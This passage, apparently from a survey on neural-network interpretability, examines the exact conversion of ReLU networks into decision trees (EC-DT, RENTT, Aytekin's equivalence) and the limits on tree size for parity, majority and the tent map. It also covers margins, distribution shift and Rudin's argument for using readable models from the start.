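When each feature is 0 or 1, this network computes the rule "exactly one of them is 1", the earlier example on which a greedy algorithm fails. Exact conversion avoids this failure by taking the tree's tests from the network's weights.

It does not find the smallest tree, however. The root test sends inputs whose features are close together to two different leaves, both of which predict "negative". A tree that first tests $x_1 - x_2 > 0.5$, then $x_2 - x_1 > 0.5$, gives the same classes with two tests and three leaves. The converted tree has an extra test because it separates inputs by which of the network's units are active, even when the class is the same.

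### Two versions of the claim

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *An Exact Transformation from Deep Neural Networks to Multi-Class Multivariate Decision Trees*, presented this construction for ReLU classifiers. They later retitled the paper *Towards Interpretable ANNs*. Their algorithm, EC-DT, first lists every combination of on and off. It then turns each combination into a set of inequalities and discards the sets that contradict themselves. (The published pseudocode has the inequalities the wrong way round, with "> 0" for units that are off, so anyone implementing it needs to swap them.)

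Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the tree grows exponentially with the network, and offer a second, approximate method called Extended C-Net. It runs inputs through the network, records the values in the last hidden layer, and grows an ordinary tree on those values. It then translates each threshold back into a weighted sum of the original features. They report that Extended C-Net gives the most compact trees, while EC-DT has the higher fidelity.

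In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) claimed more broadly that any network with any activation function is equivalent to a decision tree. The derivation covers activation functions made of straight pieces. A unit with $k$ pieces becomes a node with $k$ branches, so a ReLU unit has two. Aytekin extends this to convolutional layers, to skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output), and to recurrent networks by treating each time step as another layer.

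For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, the claim holds only for an infinite tree, which has no practical use. Aytekin treats a smooth curve as infinitely many straight pieces, so the tree has infinitely many branches at its first node, and concedes that this "might not be a useful result". A finite tree requires replacing the curve with a few straight pieces, and it then matches the altered network instead of the original.

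The derivation also represents each piece of the activation function by its slope alone. That works for ReLU and leaky ReLU, whose pieces all pass through zero, but not for a function that levels off at 1, where the slope is 0 and the output is 1. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing constant, handles the constants in the network's weighted sums explicitly, and extends the proof to max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image.

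### How many branches contain any inputs

With $N$ ReLU units, a tree that tests every unit on every path has $2^N$ leaves before it tests the output. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units would already give $2^{64}$ branches, about 18 billion billion. But most of these may be empty, because no input can satisfy all the tests leading to them.

The number of non-empty branches depends on how many features there are. With two features, each unit in the first layer is on at one side of a straight line and off at the other. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the tenth line crosses at most nine others. These crossings cut it into ten pieces, and each piece divides one existing region in two. Ten lines therefore make at most $1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 56$ regions, although ten units allow 1,024 patterns. In general, one layer of $N$ units on $d$ features has at most

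$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{N}{i}$$

regions, where $\binom{N}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ units out of $N$. With 64 units and four features, the limit is 679,121, far below $2^{64}$ but still far too many to read. Once there are at least as many features as units, the sum equals $2^N$, and it is possible for every pattern to occur. A small image has hundreds of pixels, so for images the number of features sets no useful limit on a layer of 64 units.

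A second layer can cut each of these regions again. If it also has ten units, they switch at straight lines within each first-layer region, so with two features the network has at most $56 \times 56 = 3{,}136$ regions, far fewer than the more than a million on/off patterns that twenty units allow.

Linear programming can find the empty branches, as it did in Moayyedi and Yang's hardened trees, and removing them never changes the tree's output. In Aytekin's simplest experiment, a leaky ReLU network with four hidden units and one input learned to approximate $y = x^2$ between −2.5 and 2.5. The full tree has 16 leaves, but several paths contradict themselves, for example by requiring both $x < -1.16$ and $x \ge 0.32$. Only five leaves remain after cleaning:

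| Range of $x$ | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | $-3.67x - 3.22$ |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | $-1.00x - 0.12$ |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | $2.37x - 0.50$ |
| 0.32 to 1 | $0.55x + 0.09$ |
| above 1 | $3.47x - 2.83$ |

A second network of the same size, but with two inputs instead of one, learned to separate two interlocking half-moons. Its cleaned tree is already fairly large, with 15 oblique tests and 16 leaves.

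### Building only the branches that data reach

EC-DT removes impossible branches after listing them all, so it cannot handle more than a few dozen units. Monke and colleagues' algorithm, RENTT, instead runs a dataset through the network, notes which activation patterns occur, and builds only the paths for those patterns. For each network in the table below, the tree had the same accuracy as the network:

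| Dataset | Examples | Hidden units | Nodes in the tree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 178 | 12 | 68 | 92% |
| Iris | 150 | 12 | 114 | 77% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 12 | 169 | 75% |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 12 | 398 | 94% |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 96 | 7,638,684 | 88% |

The forest tree has about 13 nodes for every example in the dataset, so a list of the examples and their classes would have far fewer entries. The smaller trees can also be needlessly large. Two thresholds on petal size classify about 96% of the Iris flowers correctly, but the Iris tree uses 114 nodes to reproduce a network that classifies 77% correctly. Monke and colleagues also trained a 12-unit network to compute $4x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$. The network learned the formula almost perfectly, but its tree had 48 nodes, although a single leaf can hold the formula.

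RENTT's running time and memory use grow much more slowly with network size than EC-DT's. Monke and colleagues compared the two methods on the Iris, diabetes and car data, using networks of increasing size, and fitted running time and memory use as powers of the number of hidden units. The exponents for running time were between 1.3 and 1.5 for RENTT and about 19 for EC-DT. For memory, they were 1.7 to 1.9 for RENTT and about 8.6 for EC-DT.

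From these fits, they estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden units would take RENTT between 3 and 30 minutes, and EC-DT around $10^{57}$ seconds. The EC-DT estimate is probably much too low. If EC-DT's work doubles with each extra unit, no fixed power describes its growth, and a power of 19 matches it only at around 27 units. At 10,000 units, the time in seconds would then be a number with about 3,000 digits.

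RENTT's growth is modest because each example follows only one path. A tree built from 150 flowers therefore has at most 150 leaves, and its number of nodes is at most 150 times its number of levels. With the dataset fixed, adding units makes the paths longer but cannot produce more paths than examples. The fitted powers therefore apply to small datasets, and a larger dataset can make the tree much bigger.

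Memory is the first limit in practice. At 10,000 units, estimated memory use ranges from 31 to 630 GB, while the computer in the experiments had 96 GB. Image networks can easily exceed 10,000 units because each convolutional filter switches on or off separately at every position. One layer with 64 filters can have 65,536 units on a 32-by-32-pixel image. Monke and colleagues prove that their construction covers convolutional and recurrent networks, but their software handles only fully connected ones.

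### What "exact" means after pruning

Removing the branches that no input can reach leaves a tree that still matches the network on every possible input. If the tree keeps only the branches that the data reach, it matches the network on that data but may have no path for a new input. Monke and colleagues explain that the software could add the missing path, but it would have to keep the original network in memory. They could instead remove only the unreachable branches, which would restore full exactness but take much more memory and time.

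They chose the branches using both the training and the test data, so the trees were bound to match the networks' test accuracy. This match doesn't measure how often a new input would have no path through the tree.

A standard estimate of that rate, due to Good and Turing, is the share of existing examples whose pattern occurred only once. If 300 of 1,000 patients each have a unique pattern, roughly 30% of new patients will have a pattern missing from the tree. The share may be close to 100% in larger networks. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (Mouton and Davel, 2021) cites a finding that almost every example has its own pattern in the shallower layers of a deep network. A data-pruned tree for such a network amounts to a list of the training examples.

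Mouton and Davel convert each layer to a separate tree. In deeper layers, examples of the same class tend to share a pattern, so a tree built on a deep layer could be small. But like a neural-backed decision tree, it would test features that nobody has explained.

A surrogate tree, by contrast, classifies every input but sometimes gives a different class from the network. The missing path is arguably the safer failure because it is obvious when it happens. Aytekin suggests treating inputs that reach untrained parts of the tree as invalid where the application permits it. A hospital could use a missing path as a warning that the network's training data included no patient like this one.

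### Whether an exact tree makes a network interpretable

Aytekin argues that the equivalence helps to "tackle the black-box nature of neural networks". The $x^2$ network is the best evidence for this. Its five formulas show that it did not learn the curve's symmetry, since the breaks between them are at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1. The outer formulas also continue as straight lines, so at $x = 5$ the network outputs about 14.5 instead of 25. A surrogate tree grown on inputs between −2.5 and 2.5 would reveal nothing reliable about the network's behavior outside that range.

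The half-moon tree is harder to read, but Aytekin plots its regions and finds some that contain no training data. These regions are useful to see because the network is extrapolating there. A tree pruned using the training data would omit them, although RENTT can still reveal patterns that only a few examples share.

An exact tree also supports conclusions about the network that a surrogate cannot. Each leaf has a complete list of inequalities and a formula, so a program can compute the smallest change to an input that would alter the network's answer, or check that no input in a certain range gets a forbidden answer. Monke and colleagues list several such uses but leave most of them to future work. Controllers are a natural application, because a mistake can be dangerous and the number of inputs is sometimes small. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With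 Decision Trees* (2023) illustrates its definitions with a ReLU network with two inputs and one hidden unit.

None of this requires a person to read the tree, and a person could do so only for the smallest networks. In the forest-cover tree, a path can have up to 96 tests, each with 54 weights and a constant, for a total of 5,280 numbers. A whole network of that shape has 5,831. Following one prediction through the tree could therefore mean reading nearly as many numbers as the network contains, and there are hundreds of thousands of examples whose paths may differ. Perfect fidelity alone does not make a model readable, since the network reproduces its own behaviour perfectly and is still hard to read.

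Monke and colleagues largely agree. They conclude that their method avoids the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but also write that the trees are "too complex to understand" without further simplification. To simplify the trees, they calculate feature importances. Within a leaf, a feature's effect is its weight in the leaf's formula, and its contribution to a prediction is that weight multiplied by the feature's value. For the formula $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$ and the input (4, 1), the contributions are 8 and −3.

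The weights in the leaf's formula are exact, but finding them doesn't require a tree. They are the gradient of the network's output score with respect to the features, which standard software computes in one backward pass. The tree is more useful for grouping inputs that share a formula.

The overall importances call for some caution because Monke and colleagues give every activation pattern the same weight. If a feature has an effect of 1 in a region with 990 examples and 9 in a region with 10, their method gives an average of 5, while the average over examples is 1.08. They describe their importances as "ground truth" and report that established methods such as SHAP differ from them by more than 150% on most datasets. But SHAP compares a prediction with a baseline, and RENTT multiplies weights by feature values, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. Monke and colleagues also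 note that importance has more than one meaning.

### The smallest exact tree

The tree in the worked example has one more test than it needs, and a tree converted from a large network could have a great many unnecessary tests. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents the method mentioned earlier for finding the smallest tree that matches a random forest everywhere. The method applies to any ensemble of trees that vote, and it uses axis-aligned tests.

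An ensemble tests a finite number of thresholds on each feature. Together these cut the input space into a grid of cells, and the ensemble gives the same class throughout each cell. The smallest tree only needs thresholds from this grid. To find it, the algorithm works out the minimum depth $\Phi$ for every box $R$ made of neighbouring cells. If the whole box has one class, the depth is 0. Otherwise the algorithm tries every cut and keeps the best:

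$$\Phi(R) = \min_{\text{cuts}} \left[\, 1 + \max\left(\Phi(R_{\text{left}}), \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\right) \right]$$

Two features with nine thresholds each give 100 cells and 3,025 boxes, which are easy to handle, but ten such features give 10 billion cells. Vidal and colleagues use bounds to skip many of the boxes and find optimal trees for several real datasets. But finding an optimal tree is NP-hard, whether the aim is to minimize depth or number of leaves, and they prove that even checking whether a given tree matches the ensemble everywhere is just as hard.

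The resulting tree can be large. In the worst case, the smallest tree is as deep as all the trees in the ensemble combined, so 100 trees of depth 5 could require a depth of 500, though Vidal and colleagues find that the depth is usually far lower in practice. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) adds that these trees contain many regions that don't help classify actual samples, the same problem that led Monke and colleagues to prune by data.

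The borders between a ReLU network's regions slope, and they bend wherever a unit in an earlier layer switches, so there is no such grid and no short list of cuts to choose from. Exact conversion still produces a faithful tree, but it does not guarantee that the tree is close to the smallest possible. In the same month that Nguyen and colleagues published their method, Vidal and colleagues wrote that faithfulness is "typically not achievable" for neural networks.

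Converting a tree into a network is much easier. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) rewrites any oblique tree as a ReLU network that always makes the same decision. A tree with $k$ tests on $n$ features becomes a network with $k(n+1)$ trainable weights, the same as the number of parameters in the tree's tests. After training, the network converts back into a tree of the same shape.

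Converting a network into a tree can greatly increase the model's size because a network uses each unit in many regions at once, while a tree has to repeat the test on every branch. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that $M$ units are enough to represent an oblique tree with $2^M$ leaves. Twenty units can therefore represent a tree with more than a million leaves. Whether a much smaller tree would be equivalent depends on the function the network computes.

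## Functions that small networks compute and small trees cannot

For some functions, every small tree disagrees with the network on nearly half of the inputs, so no search method or number of queries can find an accurate small tree. Boix-Adserà notes that networks do learn functions that no small tree expresses. Whether an accurate small tree exists also depends on which inputs occur and how often, so a claim that one does or doesn't exist means little without a specified input distribution.

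### Parity

The parity of a row of bits (features that are 0 or 1) is odd if the number of 1s is odd, and even otherwise. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute it with one unit per bit. Let $s = x_1 + \dots + x_n$ be the number of 1s. Every hidden unit adds up all the bits, and the units differ only in the constant they subtract:

$$p = \text{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-2) - \dots \pm 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-n+1)$$

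As $s$ increases, this sum zigzags between 0 and 1, reaching 1 at odd values of $s$ and 0 at even values. For an input with three 1s, the sum is $3 - 4 + 2 = 1$. The network predicts "odd" when $p$ is above 1/2. For 20 bits, it needs 20 units.

Now suppose all $2^n$ inputs are equally likely, and take any axis-aligned tree with $L$ leaves. If the path to a leaf tests fewer than $n$ bits, at least one bit is still free there. Pair up the inputs at the leaf that differ only in that bit. One of each pair is odd and the other even, so the leaf is right on exactly half of its inputs, whichever class it gives. Only a leaf whose path tests all $n$ bits can do better, and it holds a single input. Each such leaf gains at most half an input over guessing, so the tree is right on at most $2^{n-1} + L/2$ inputs:

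$$\text{fidelity} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{L}{2^{n+1}}$$

For 20 bits and 1,000 leaves, fidelity is at most about 50.05%, and reaching 90% would take at least 838,861 leaves. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) uses the same function to prove that a tree with accuracy $0.5 + \gamma$ on $d$ features can need a size of at least $\gamma 2^d$.

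Combining the single-bit conditions into another kind of rule doesn't help much either. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) credits Johan Håstad with proving in 1986 that circuits with few layers of "and", "or" and "not" gates must be exponentially large to approximate parity.

Oblique tests help because they can compare $s$ itself with a threshold. With 20 bits, $s$ has only 21 possible values, so 21 leaves are enough and no path needs more than five tests. A person doesn't need the tree, because the rule "count the 1s and check whether the total is odd" completely describes the function the network computes.

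### The diagonal

The rule "positive when $x_1 > x_2$" is much easier for axis-aligned trees to approximate. With inputs uniformly distributed over the unit square, the staircase from the earlier example has an error of $1/(2L)$ with $L$ leaves, so 16 leaves give an error of 1/32, or a fidelity of 96.9%.

No other axis-aligned tree with 16 leaves has a lower error. Each leaf is a box, and if the diagonal runs through it for a length $\ell$, measured along the $x_1$ axis, the box contains a square of side $\ell$ that the diagonal cuts in half. The leaf assigns one class to both halves, so it is wrong on an area of at least $\ell^2/2$. The lengths add up to 1 over all $L$ leaves, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, so the total error is at least $1/(2L)$. For 16 leaves, this bound is 1/32, equal to the error above.

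The same boundary becomes almost as hard as parity if the inputs lie close to it. Suppose the inputs are 1,000 pairs of points along the diagonal, with one point of each pair just above it and the other just below, so close together that no threshold on either feature separates more than one pair. One oblique test classifies every point correctly. A tree with 16 leaves has 15 single-feature tests, so at least 985 pairs stay together in a leaf, and the tree gets exactly one point right in each of them. Its fidelity is therefore at most $1{,}015/2{,}000$, or 50.75%.

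Moshkovitz and colleagues prove the general version. For any tree size and any $\gamma > 0$, there is a dataset with two features that a straight line separates perfectly but on which every tree of that size has an accuracy below $0.5 + \gamma$. They conclude that the data must be bounded, but this is not enough, because the pairs above all fit inside the unit square. The difficulty depends on how close the two classes come to each other relative to the range of the features.

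### Majority

For odd $n$, the majority function outputs 1 if more than half of its $n$ input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A network needs no hidden layer to compute it, since one unit can sum the bits and compare the total with $n/2$. The boundary is again a single slanted cut, now in $n$ dimensions, and the smallest axis-aligned tree that computes the function grows exponentially with $n$.

Small trees cannot compute majority partly because no single bit often affects the result. With 101 uniform random bits, flipping one changes the majority only if the other 100 are tied, which happens 8% of the time. *Every decision tree has an influential variable* shows that a small tree whose two outputs are about equally likely must have an influential variable, and no variable in majority has much influence.

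O'Donnell and Servedio, in *Learning Monotone Decision Trees in Polynomial Time*, show that a monotone function computed by a tree of size $s$ has average sensitivity at most $\sqrt{\log s}$. A function is monotone if turning a 0 into a 1 never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". Its average sensitivity is the expected number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Majority is monotone and has average sensitivity of about $0.8\sqrt{n}$, so a tree that computes it exactly has at least $2^{0.63n}$ leaves.

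A similar argument covers trees that only approximate majority. Write each bit as +1 or −1, call their total $S$, and write the tree's answer $T$ as +1 or −1 too. Consider the average of $T \times S$ over all inputs:

1. Bits that the tree doesn't test on a path contribute nothing to this average, because they are equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the tree answers.
2. The bits it does test behave like a random walk that stops at the leaf. The mean square of their total equals the average path length $a$, so the average of $T \times S$ is at most $\sqrt{a}$.
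3. If $T$ were always the true majority, $T \times S$ would be the size of $S$, which averages at least $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$.
4. If the tree is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, this lowers the average by at most $2\sqrt{n\varepsilon}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Putting these together gives, for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.159,

$$a \ge n\left(\sqrt{2/\pi} - 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

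On uniform bits, a tree with $L$ leaves has an average path length of at most $\log_2 L$, so a tree that averages $a$ tests also needs at least $2^a$ leaves. By the formula, 95% fidelity on 101 bits requires an average of 12.4 tests and more than 5,000 leaves. On 1,001 bits, it requires an average of 123 tests and more than $10^{37}$ leaves.

These limits are well below what a tree needs. Every bit counts equally toward the majority, so a tree that tests at most $m$ bits can do no better than take the majority of any $m$. For large $n$, this agrees with the majority of all $n$ bits on a share $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\sqrt{m/n})/\pi$ of inputs. Testing half the bits gives 75% agreement, and reaching 90% requires testing about nine tenths of them.

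Unlike parity, majority can be approximated more compactly in another rule format, a list of "and" rules that predicts "positive" if any rule applies. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) reports that such a list can approximate majority with error $\varepsilon$ at a size of $2^{O(\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon)}$. For a fixed small error, the exponent grows with $\sqrt{n}$, whereas a tree's must grow with $n$. The list is still exponentially large, so it would be hard to read.

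### The tent map

In parity, the diagonal and majority, one weighted sum contains everything the tree needs to know. Depth allows a network to defeat oblique trees as well. The tent map

$$m(z) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(z) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(z - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ goes from 0 to 1/2, and falls back to 0 as $z$ goes on to 1. It uses two ReLU units. Feeding its output back into another copy gives two tents side by side, because each rising or falling stretch of the first map becomes a complete tent. Starting from 0.3, successive outputs are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. (Telgarsky's version has a third ReLU unit around the whole expression, but it changes nothing for inputs between 0 and 1.)

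Ten copies in a row use 20 units in ten layers. The resulting function has 1,024 rising and falling stretches, each of which crosses 1/2 once. If the network predicts "positive" above 1/2, the class changes at 1,024 points, which split the range from 0 to 1 into 1,025 intervals. With only one feature, each leaf of a tree covers a single interval, so an exact tree needs 1,025 leaves.

Even an approximate tree needs many leaves, because the classes alternate so quickly that a leaf covering many intervals is right on about half of them. With inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, a tree with $L$ leaves has a fidelity of at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + (L-1)/2048$, which is 54.8% for 100 leaves. Adding more features does not help, even if the tree can use oblique tests. Telgarsky proves that a tree with $k$ nodes divides any straight line into at most $k$ pieces, with a constant answer on each.

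Exact trees for the four functions compare as follows:

| Function | Network | Leaves, axis-aligned | Leaves, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 20 bits | 20 ReLU units | 1,048,576 | at most 21 |
| Diagonal of the unit square | one weighted sum | no finite number | 2 |
| Majority of 101 bits | one weighted sum | about $4 \times 10^{29}$ | 2 |
| Tent map, ten times | 20 ReLU units | 1,025 | 1,025 |

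Telgarsky's main theorem extends this to weighted sums of many trees, such as those that boosting produces. One network in his construction has 62 layers and 93 units, and any weighted sum of trees with up to 134 million nodes in total differs from its output by at least 1/64 on average. The network's description can be even shorter than its number of units suggests, because every layer repeats the same operation. Telgarsky's earlier paper, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), points out that a recurrent network needs only a constant number of parameters for a classification problem of this kind.

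A trained network is unlikely to arrive at such a function by accident. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the theorem concerns "some explicit functions", which were constructed to make depth useful. In the example above, shifting the input by 0.001 is enough to change the class almost anywhere, and few real quantities behave like that. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) trained networks on a smoothed version of a much smaller alternating problem, and one with five layers reached 99.04% accuracy. The paper smoothed the problem because it considers training deep, narrow networks on very few points a major challenge.

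In the other direction, a network can imitate a tree more easily if only the class has to match. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studies networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width but a bounded total penalty on their weights. No such network can reproduce the jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of a tree's box. Yet Kumar constructs a smooth score with a finite penalty that crosses a fixed cutoff exactly at that edge, so it assigns the same classes as the tree. Two models can therefore have 100% fidelity while their scores differ considerably.

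### Few features and few kinds of input

A small tree always exists if the network's class depends on only a few yes/no features, because $k$ relevant features need at most $2^k$ leaves, however many other features there are. For example, the parity of three bits out of 1,000 needs eight leaves. The same is not true of continuous features. The tent map has only one feature and the diagonal only two, but small trees cannot compute either.

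A weaker condition bounds the total influence instead of the number of relevant features. For uniform bits, total influence equals average sensitivity. *Decision trees and influences of variables over product probability spaces* proves that a function with total influence $B$ has an approximating tree with error $\varepsilon$ and depth at most $e^{CB/\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ is a constant, regardless of the number of features. But for $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the bound is $e^{100C}$, so it does little to guarantee a tree that people could read.

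In practice, the distribution of the data may help more. If only the first of 20 bits varies, parity depends on that bit alone, and a tree with one test matches the network on every input that occurs. If the bits come in ten identical pairs, the number of 1s is always even and a single leaf is enough. A tree never needs more than 30 leaves to match the network on data with only 30 distinct inputs.

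A small tree can also predict parity well on less restricted inputs. Suppose the 20 bits are independent but each is 1 only 1% of the time, as with a list of rare diagnoses. A tree can test the bits in turn, predict "odd" as soon as it finds a 1, and predict "even" if it finds none. It is wrong only when the number of 1s is even and above zero, which happens for 1.6% of inputs. This tree has 21 leaves and a fidelity of 98.4%, whereas no tree of that size could get above 50.001% on uniform bits. A single leaf that always predicts "even" would score 83.4%, so the extra leaves remove about nine tenths of its errors.

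### Classes separated by a margin

The tree fails on the pairs along the diagonal because points of opposite classes come arbitrarily close there. Suppose no input falls in the band where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by less than 0.05. A staircase boundary with ten steps, each 0.1 wide, then fits inside the band, so a tree with 20 leaves can classify every remaining point of the unit square correctly, whatever the distribution.

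Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, show that this contrast is part of a general pattern. They fix a function and a set of permitted tests, and ask how deep a tree has to be on the worst distribution of inputs. If the set of tests is simple enough (it must have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, as axis-aligned and oblique thresholds both do), only three outcomes are possible:

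- For some distributions, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the function.
- For every distribution, some tree gets as close as one likes, but no formula based on the required accuracy can limit the depth for all distributions.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

One example is a disk in the plane. A tree that uses only vertical cuts cannot approximate it. A tree with cuts at any angle can, but it has to grow as the inputs crowd towards the circle. If a ring around the disk contains no inputs, the boundary of a polygon fits inside the ring, and a tree of fixed depth can test the polygon's sides. Similarly, a tree with axis-aligned tests can approximate a diagonal boundary, but it has to grow as the inputs crowd towards the diagonal, unless a band around the diagonal contains no inputs, in which case a fixed depth is enough.

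Surprisingly, there is no intermediate case, such as one where the depth has to grow slowly as the required error shrinks. The proof starts from the assumption that trees of some fixed depth can beat 50% accuracy by a fixed amount on every distribution. A majority vote over a limited number of these trees can then be right on any finite set of inputs. Chaining the voting trees together gives one deeper tree, whose depth doesn't depend on the distribution.

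However, a fixed depth can still be very large. Parity of 20 bits also belongs to the third case, because a tree that tests all 20 bits is always right, but no much smaller tree is accurate on uniformly random bits. Bressan and colleagues also don't address how much computation is needed to find the tree.

Moshkovitz and colleagues obtain a more concrete bound from a linear margin. The features lie between −1 and 1, and some weighted sum $w \cdot x$, whose weights have absolute values adding up to 1, is at least $\gamma$ for every positive input and at most $-\gamma$ for every negative one. They prove that, on any distribution of such inputs, a test of one feature is right with probability at least

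$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{2} - \alpha$$

for any $\alpha > 0$, however small. A short argument explains why. Reverse features where necessary so that no weight is negative. Pick feature $i$ with probability $w_i$ and a threshold at random between −1 and 1, and predict "positive" if the feature is above the threshold. The chance of predicting "positive" is $(1 + w \cdot x)/2$, so this random test is right on every single input with probability at least $(1 + \gamma)/2$. At least one test must do as well as the average test.

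An earlier result by Kearns and Mansour turns such slightly useful tests into an accurate tree. A CART-type algorithm reaches accuracy $1 - \varepsilon$ with a tree of size

$$(1/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$$

given enough examples. This doesn't depend on the number of features, and it covers greedy growth, which fails completely on uniform parity. If the labels come from a network, the theorem guarantees fidelity instead of accuracy.

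The exponent in the bound can make the tree impractically large. If majority is restricted to inputs where at least 60% of the bits agree, and bits are written as +1 and −1, the margin is $\gamma = 0.2$. A sample of about 65 bits then has the same majority as the whole input at least 95% of the time, whether the input has 1,000 bits or a million. But an ordinary tree that computes the majority of 65 bits has about $7 \times 10^{18}$ leaves. Without the 60% condition, the margin is only $1/n$, and the bound grows even faster than the true size of the tree.

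The margin is much more useful with a more compact format than a tree. Moshkovitz and colleagues also construct a risk score, which checks a list of single-feature conditions and predicts "positive" if at least half of them hold. It needs only $O(\gamma^{-2} \log(1/\varepsilon))$ conditions. The score is a single m-of-n test, like those TREPAN uses in its nodes, and it would replace the $7 \times 10^{18}$ leaves with a count over 65 bits.

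It is less clear how often real data have a useful margin. The researchers took 13 datasets and removed the examples that a linear classifier got wrong. They removed 13% on average and concluded that these datasets are close to linearly separable. But in eight of the datasets, the margin after removal was below 0.01, which makes $1/\gamma^2$ larger than 10,000 and the bound on tree size uninformative. One of the two largest margins, 0.33, came from a bank's marketing data after 10% of the examples were removed. Only 11% of the customers in those data were positive, so the procedure may have removed most of the positive examples. Small accurate trees can exist for such datasets, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

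### When the inputs change

A tree that is small only because of the input distribution can fail completely on other inputs. In the example where only the first bit varies, the tree agrees with the network on all the data. If the other 19 bits start to vary evenly and independently, agreement drops to 50%. For the rare-diagnosis tree, agreement drops from 98.4% to 50.0001% if every bit becomes equally likely to be 0 or 1. The network hasn't changed in either case, and fidelity measured on the old test set would stay the same.

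If a shift makes no kind of input more than three times as common, the rate of disagreement between the tree and the network can at most triple, for example from 2% of inputs to 6%. This limit does not cover inputs that never occurred before, such as patients from a hospital that records its data differently.

A user can detect poor fidelity by running the tree and the network on the same inputs and counting disagreements. A hospital could do this every day because it does not require true labels, which are needed to measure accuracy and may arrive months later or never. The count does not cover future inputs, and a user cannot tell whether the models disagree on a particular input without running both.

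### Rudin's dilemma

Even when a small and fairly faithful tree exists, it may not be worth having. Cynthia Rudin, who worked on Rashomon sets with Semenova and Parr, published this objection in 2019. It runs as follows:

1. A readable model of a network either gives the network's answer on every input or gives a different answer on some.
2. If it always gives the same answer, people can use it instead, and the network is unnecessary.
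3. If it sometimes gives a different answer, it misdescribes the network there, and people who trust it will sometimes be misled.
4. So, for decisions with high stakes, people should use a readable model from the start instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards.

Moshkovitz and colleagues take the third point as a reason to study readable models directly, because explaining a model afterwards adds a new source of error. They also note that such explanations can be manipulated.

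The second step is sound for a deployed system, but the network can still be useful for producing the tree. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four of its datasets because they learned from a network. Someone can train a network, extract a tree from it and then discard the network, which is consistent with Rudin's conclusion about what to deploy. The argument also requires a tree that is both readable and faithful. For large networks, exact conversion produces trees that are faithful but too large to read, so replacing the network with one of them gains nothing.

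Giving up the network is a serious loss when the best readable model is much less accurate. Rudin argues that such gaps are rarer than people assume, and Kumar cites recent work in which carefully tuned readable models rival opaque ones in some settings. In the sepsis experiments, the tree trained directly on the labels predicted ventilation better than the penalised network did. The gap is larger for photographs, as the soft trees showed. If the labels depended on the parity of 20 uniform bits, no small axis-aligned tree could replace the network, but "count the 1s" would still be a readable model. The dilemma concerns readable models in general, so showing that no small tree exists does not resolve it.

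The third step has a weakness, because a wrong explanation misleads only someone who relies on it where it is wrong. A user who runs the tree beside the network, as a hospital could with the sepsis trees, can ignore the tree's path whenever the two disagree. If nearly all the disagreements fall in one or two leaves, the user can also add a warning to those leaves, and the rest of the tree is more reliable than the tree as a whole.

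However, a tree can match the network's output for one input and still mislead readers about how the network would respond to a slightly different input, which is often what people want from an explanation. Suppose a patient has only the first of the 20 rare diagnoses. The tree and the parity network both output "odd", and the tree's path tests only the first diagnosis. A reader would conclude that adding the second diagnosis makes no difference. Adding it leaves the tree's output the same but changes the network's to "even". Sampling the network's outputs throughout the leaf, as REASONX does, would expose the error.

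Auditing requires less of a surrogate tree, because an auditor can treat each rule as a hypothesis and test it on the network, as Bastani and colleagues did with the rule about nail infections. A false rule then wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false report. The auditor may also have no say in which model the company deploys, in which case they can't follow the advice to use a readable one from the start.

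A tree is much less useful for showing that a network does *not* do something. Even if a tree with 98% fidelity never tests ethnicity, the network could still reject every member of an ethnic group that makes up 2% of applicants, with all the disagreements falling on that group. To rule this out, the auditor has to examine the network itself, for example by giving it pairs of applications that differ only in ethnicity or a closely related feature.

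## Recovering a tree that the network has already learned

An auditor who knows that a small tree matches a network still has to find that tree, and greedy methods like TREPAN and CART can miss it even on easy problems. Suppose the inputs are 100 random bits and the network has learned a tree that tests $x_1$ first. If $x_1$ is 0, the class is positive when $x_2$ is 1. If $x_1$ is 1, the class is positive when $x_3$ is 0. This tree has three tests and four leaves. But testing $x_1$ alone leaves an even mix of classes on both sides, so a greedy algorithm starts with $x_2$ or $x_3$ and then needs five tests and six leaves to match the network.

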